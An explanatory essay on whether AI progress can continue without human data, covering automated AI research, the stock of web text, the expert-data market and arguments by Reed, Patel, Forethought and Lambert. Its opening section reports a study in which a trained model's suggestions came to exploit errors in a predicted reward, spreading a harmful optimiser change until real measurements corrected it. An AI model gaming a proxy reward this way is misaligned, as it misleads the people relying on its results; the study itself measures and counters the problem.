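*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that combines a model's judgements with occasional outside checks. The researchers trained a model to suggest changes to how small language models learn, such as a different optimisation method. The true reward for a suggestion is how much it lowers the small model's loss on text kept aside for testing, and measuring that requires training the small model. The researchers calculate that doing this for 25,600 suggestions, at 45 hours of processor time each, would cost over $16 million.

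They therefore had GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, predict the gain from each suggestion using a list of real experiments. At first, when the researchers compared pairs of suggestions, the predicted order matched the real one 72% of the time. But as training went on, the suggestions came to exploit errors in the predictions, as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. By step 128, the predicted order was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

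For example, GPT-6-sol predicted that a change to the optimiser of a model called NanoChat would help, but in a real run it did harm. Without that result on the list, training kept rewarding the change, and the share of NanoChat suggestions that used it rose from 30% to 79%.

To prevent this, Lin's team paused at intervals, tested the suggestions with the highest predicted gains and added the measured results to the list. The accuracy of the predictions then stayed between 61% and 69%. Once the list included the NanoChat result, the share of NanoChat suggestions using the harmful change fell to 8%. The main version needed only 200 real training runs, 100 at the start and 100 in three later batches, while the predictions supplied rewards for many thousands of suggestions.

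The choice of experiments mattered as well as their number. Each of these versions used 200 real runs, and the last column gives the average improvement on new tasks in thousandths of a bit per byte of text:

| How the second 100 experiments were chosen | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted gains during training | 17.1 |
| At random, before training | 14.8 |
| At random from the model's suggestions during training | 10.8 |

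Testing the most promising suggestions catches the overestimates that training is about to reinforce. But the version that received all its experiments in advance still did much better than GPT-6-sol's own suggestions, which averaged 6.5. So a model can learn a good deal even from a fixed set of real results before the predictions become unreliable.

About 39% of the best version's suggestions for standard language models still made the models worse, so a suggestion needs to be tested in a real run before anyone adopts it. Lin and colleagues put together the first experiments themselves. During training, the correction came from the loss of newly trained models on text they had not seen, so people did not need to judge the suggestions.

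## Whether AI progress can continue without people

A company needs human text, expert data and researchers to build a leading model, and a shortage of any one could slow the company down. Text is the easiest of the three to count.

### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that by 2024 developers would have used all the good public text that people have written. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues moved the date to 2028, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032.

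Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much web text is available for AI training, starting from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index contains roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their median is 510 trillion because each of these numbers is uncertain. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once developers have removed duplicates. But developers can train on the same text several times, which the researchers treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting them three times gives 306 trillion. Their published estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

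The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring the largest to 332 trillion tokens, which fits the median date of 2028.

Research published in the meantime moved the date. In 2022, the researchers assumed that about half of any good dataset had to come from sources such as books and scientific papers, and they counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality. Later work found that carefully filtered web pages could do better than such sources, which multiplied the estimate by five. The finding that models can learn from the same text several times multiplied it again, by two to five.

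The date when the stock of text runs out also depends on the size of the models companies train. Many companies "overtrain", meaning they train a smaller model on more text than would be optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 would use up the stock by 2027, and by a factor of 100, by 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues don't expect progress to stop at that point. Developers could keep making models larger without adding text. Before the gains levelled off, this could improve the models as much as a 100-fold increase in computing power normally would. Developers would then need new methods, which the researchers expect them to find.

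According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used to train on it grows fourfold. At these rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about 1,000 times more computing power. Developers will therefore want to know how much they can gain by using more computing power on the same text.

### Repeating and rewriting text

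Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of training on the same text again. If a model makes several passes over *U* tokens, and so trains on *D* tokens in total, the value of a repeated token is

*η* = (*U*<sub>eq</sub> − *U*) / (*D* − *U*)

where *U*<sub>eq</sub> is the amount of text that would have produced the same loss in a single pass. Suppose a model makes four passes over 1 billion tokens and ends up as good as one that trained once on 3.1 billion different tokens. The three extra passes were worth 2.1 billion new tokens, so each repeated token was worth 0.7 of a new one.

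In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a token in the second pass through the training text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300. Repeating one block of text many times before moving on to the next gave much worse results than repeating the whole collection.

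When the amount of training text is fixed, more computing power eventually makes a model worse. For 0.5 billion tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the text. Beyond that, the harm from repetition outweighs the benefit of a larger model or another pass. Their main experiments used very small models, with at most 361 million parameters. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) used far more text and found that two passes over 200 billion tokens gave nearly the same performance as one pass over 400 billion different tokens.

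This limit depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues also found that larger models eventually got worse when trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens. But larger models kept improving with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further, and two models with 300 million parameters each did better than one with 600 million.

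Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these changes. This figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but much of the gain is available in practice. When they trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83% of the group's advantage.

Models can also rewrite existing text. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the best tenth of a web collection scored 42.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Adding rewritten text raised the score to 49.9% with the same amount of training. Doubling both the original high-quality text and the amount of training raised it only to 47.2%.

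*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters trained on its rewritten text outperformed models with 8 billion parameters trained on earlier synthetic collections. Its makers run a data-curation platform, so they have an interest in the result. They also found that rewriting with a model larger than 3 billion parameters helped very little. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from putting what people wrote into a more useful form, not from information added by the rewriting model.

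These results make it unlikely that progress will stop when developers run out of new text. But every method here starts with human text, so the results aren't evidence against the premise that a model's training material comes from people.

### The market for expert data

Web text rarely shows how an expert does a job step by step, so developers pay experts to supply what is missing. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor, which hires doctors and other experts to grade answers, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from developers of large general-purpose models. Mercor has told potential investors that its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

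Mercor pays its expert contractors 60% to 70% of what it bills, or more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which cites Bloomberg. By the time of that article, Mercor's annualized revenue had reached $2 billion, double what it was four months earlier. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced in November that investors had valued the company at $20 billion and that its network had more than five million experts. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to work with Chinese developers.

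Developers' spending on expert data shows that they consider it worth the price, but not that they would be unable to make progress without it. A company would pay lawyers $10 million for data that will bring in $15 million in sales, even if it could teach its model the same skills another way for $12 million.

To measure how much a developer depends on human data, one would have to see what happens when it loses its supply. Meta suspended its work with the data supplier Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, but this is a poor test because Meta could presumably get similar data from Mercor's competitors, including Scale AI, in which Meta has invested.

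The growth in revenue is more informative than the total, because if models were already replacing experts in training, developers should be buying less expert data, not more. The growth may mean that developers need new experts for every new skill, in which case spending will continue for as long as models improve. Or developers may be racing to buy knowledge that they need only once, and spending will fall when they have it. Foody, who sells specialised knowledge, expects demand for it to compound as models improve.

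Mercor's forecasts don't settle this either. Mercor expects developers of large models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. If Mercor's total revenue tripled to $6 billion a year by then, a third of that would still be more than those developers pay now.

Mercor also bought Deeptune, a company whose staff had recreated hundreds of business applications for AI systems to practise on. If such environments replace some human grading, human work will shift from judging answers to building the environments.

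### Reed on skills that need practice

Reed argues that AI systems wouldn't rapidly become superhuman at most tasks, even if they took over research at a company with all the text and expert data that money could buy. He thinks that getting good at a task takes practice, and that most tasks cannot be practised inside a data centre.

Reed distinguishes between text about a task and a record of someone doing it. Code is a record, because the text of a program is the program. A biography of a president is a description, and a model could predict every word of it without being able to run a country. Reed compares training on descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Another of his examples is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. A model trained on that advice can write more of it, but Reed finds that Claude is not very good at the game.

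A learning method that needs less data would be one remedy, but Reed replies that it wouldn't help where there is no data at all. For example, he says no company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's army most.

Another remedy would be to simulate the practice, but the simulation would have to include how the world responds. Suppose an AI system has to predict whether people would use a new kind of shop. It could simulate a million customers, but it would have to decide what they want, and real customers may not know that until they see the shop. Reed traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal their preferences by what they do in a market, so the information doesn't exist until they act.

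Reed makes the same objection to the hope that AI systems could design a method for learning on the job. To compare two such methods, the systems would need to try both on problems like those they will face in actual use.

His argument works well for shops and elections, which depend on how people react, but much less well for tasks with fixed rules. The rules of Dominion are known, so a program could play millions of games against itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. Claude may be weak at the game only because nobody has trained it to play.

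If Reed is right, people remain an important source of correction, which supports the third premise of the argument for a human limit. But customers and voters would provide the correction, so developers wouldn't have to hire anyone for it. Progress would then depend on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI rather than on how fast annotators work.

### Patel on how much data models need

Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) compares how much data people and models need to learn. A person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many.

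Models need far more practice than people do to learn a skill. A student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, whereas a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times. Patel says that teaching a model each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, rubrics and explanations.

Patel concludes that models have improved mainly because companies have added more and better data. He points out that open models are only about four months behind the leading closed ones, according to Epoch. A rival can copy a model's data by collecting its answers, but it cannot copy the details of its training that way. If those details were the main source of progress, Patel argues, catching up would be harder. (This is suggestive at best, since published research and staff who change employers also help rivals catch up.)

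Patel considers several objections to the comparison with people. One is that evolution has already trained the human brain. But the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, and only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, whereas a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to contain a trained network, though it could contain a good learning method. Another objection is that people learn from everything they see and hear. He replies that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, although they take in much less.

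A further objection is that larger models need less data, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, compared with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model by Patel's estimate. The Chinchilla formula shows how much larger models could save. When developers divide a fixed amount of computing power between *N* parameters and *D* tokens in the best way, the formula implies that

*αA*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = *βB*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

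An infinitely large model would lose nothing from its size, so it could reach the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, *D*′. The saving is

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *β*/*α*)<sup>1/β</sup>

With the original exponents, 0.34 for *α* and 0.28 for *β*, this is a factor of 8.5, close to the factor of 10 that Patel gives. Even if the 8.5 could be multiplied by the 5.17 from Kim and colleagues' methods, the combined factor would be only 44.

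Patel is right that these methods cannot close a 50,000-fold or larger gap, but the gap is probably exaggerated. A leading model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no single person does. Nobody knows how much text it would need to learn only what a typical adult knows. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, coincidentally Patel's figure for a childhood, and tested their models on easy material such as school science questions. Models can also learn some things from very few examples in the prompt, as Talkie did with simple Python programs.

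Patel doesn't think inefficient learning will keep AI from being useful, because a company has to teach a skill only once. If it costs $50 million to teach a model to prepare a certain kind of tax return, and the model then prepares 100 million of them, the training costs 50 cents per return. He expects more difficulty with jobs that keep presenting unfamiliar problems. For those jobs, he says, the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a better way to learn. He leaves the question of whether that could work for a later essay.

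### Forethought's case that progress can still accelerate

Forethought argues that AI progress could continue without people. Its essay describes a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems inside a data centre improve AI software faster and faster while the amount of hardware grows only slowly.

The answer to Patel and Reed is that learning algorithms carry over to new tasks much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was developed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. AI researchers could therefore use mathematics and programming to develop a better learning algorithm, then test it on an unfamiliar game or an accounting program. If it learned those quickly, it would probably learn many jobs outside the data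 centre quickly too.

It would still need data about those jobs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in each job could collect about 300 years of experience in four months by recording their screens and wearing cameras. This doesn't fully answer Reed, though, because recordings of existing shops don't show how customers would respond to a new kind of shop.

Forethought concedes that two data problems would slow the explosion, one of which it calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. If an AI system invented something better, the next model would understand it less well than the transformer because no such material would exist. AI systems could write the tutorials themselves, but this would take computing power, and models often learn less from model-written text than from human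 text.

The other problem is that human training data can be no better than the best human work. An AI system that reaches this ceiling has no better human work to copy. To improve further, it would have to think at length to produce a demonstration better than any it had seen, or set itself problems that are easier to check than to solve. Forethought notes that the quality of data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling may have little effect.

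The essay's author would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. The author is less confident about the time before it starts, and accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay AI systems that can do AI research.

### Whether the handicap stays the same

Forethought expects progress to keep accelerating because it thinks the handicap will be about the same at every stage. Suppose that without data problems, successive improvements would take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, so that each takes two thirds as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first step takes 50% longer and the handicap then stays the same or grows:

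| Step | No handicap | Handicap stays at 1.5 | Handicap grows by 20% per step | Handicap grows by 50% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 14.4 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 11.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 18 |

With a constant handicap, every step takes longer but progress accelerates just as before. If the handicap multiplies by 1.5 at each step (1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on), it exactly cancels the acceleration. If it grows faster than that, progress slows down. The conclusion therefore holds even if the handicap grows, as long as it grows more slowly than the steps would otherwise shrink.

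The paradigm tax probably meets this condition. If researchers find a method that lets a model master a new technique from a single paper, the model won't need millions of tutorials to master later techniques. Forethought expects that solving this problem once will be enough.

The ceiling is harder to judge. Just above it, human experts can still check some of what the models produce. Further up, each generation of models has to recognise data that is better than anything earlier generations could make, and any mistakes it misses become training data for the next. The handicap would grow if those mistakes built up. It might stay the same if AI systems could keep checking their data against experiments, proofs or finished software, but it would still grow if each generation needed slower or more expensive experiments.

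AI progress could slow even if people were no longer needed, and Forethought describes one way this could happen. Some improvements to algorithms work only when developers also use more computing power, which would grow slowly during a software intelligence explosion. The essay concedes that this could very plausibly prevent the explosion from accelerating, but attributes the problem to a shortage of computing power, not data.

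### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert also accepts that AI will speed up AI research, but in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* he predicts progress will look more linear than exponential. He thinks more will be lost to friction as companies add AI systems and computing power.

One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An AI system can try hundreds of changes to a small model and keep those that lower the model's loss. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful, and the best researchers have to balance many goals at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code that passed automatic tests, which shows a similar gap between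 scores and useful work.

He also expects each additional AI system to add less. Here he uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *k* workers and the rest cannot, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose AI systems can divide 90% of a research project among themselves, but one experienced researcher has to do the other 10%. Ten systems then make the project 5.3 times as fast, 100 make it 9.2 times as fast, and 10,000 make it almost 10 times as fast, which is the limit however many systems are added.

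This is a precise version of the claim that progress slows to the pace of human work, but the limit depends on how much of the work stays with the researcher. If AI systems learned to do half of that remaining 10%, the maximum speedup would rise from 10 to 20. If they learned to do all of it, people would no longer limit the speedup, though experiments would still take time to run. Lambert and Forethought therefore disagree mostly about how much of the work will need people as AI improves. Lambert expects progress to remain limited by the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. He also thinks people will keep deciding which projects get a company's computing power, but he considers this a minor cause of delay.

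Lambert's historical evidence is weak. He quotes an argument that progress gets harder as knowledge becomes more complex, based on a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor measure of progress, and people were doing all the research in that period, so the figure is little help in predicting what happens when the number of researchers can grow as fast as the supply of chips. His comparison with AutoML, an earlier field that tried to automate the design of models, is more relevant. He was a doctoral student at the time, and he says it never changed his job. However, AutoML systems searched for good settings and designs, and couldn't write code or read papers.

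### What automated research shows so far

Lin and colleagues' system for improving small language models is a modest example of automated AI research with measured results. It supports Forethought's view that AI research can correct itself, because training runs showed whether an idea had worked without people having to judge it.

The same experiment also supports Reed, because the system went off course without new measurements, although the task was AI research and involved nothing outside the data centre.

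These measurements were affordable because the models were small. The researchers' cost estimate comes to about $625 per training run, or $125,000 for all 200 real runs. An idea that works only in a large model needs a far more expensive test. If AI systems ran out of ideas they could test cheaply, each further improvement could cost more to check, and Forethought's handicap would grow even if no person had to judge the results.

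The experiment is too narrow to show whether Lambert is right about the best researchers. People chose the small models, decided that lower loss was the goal and built the system that tested each suggestion. The AI system made progress towards a goal it was given, which is the part of research Lambert already expects AI to automate.
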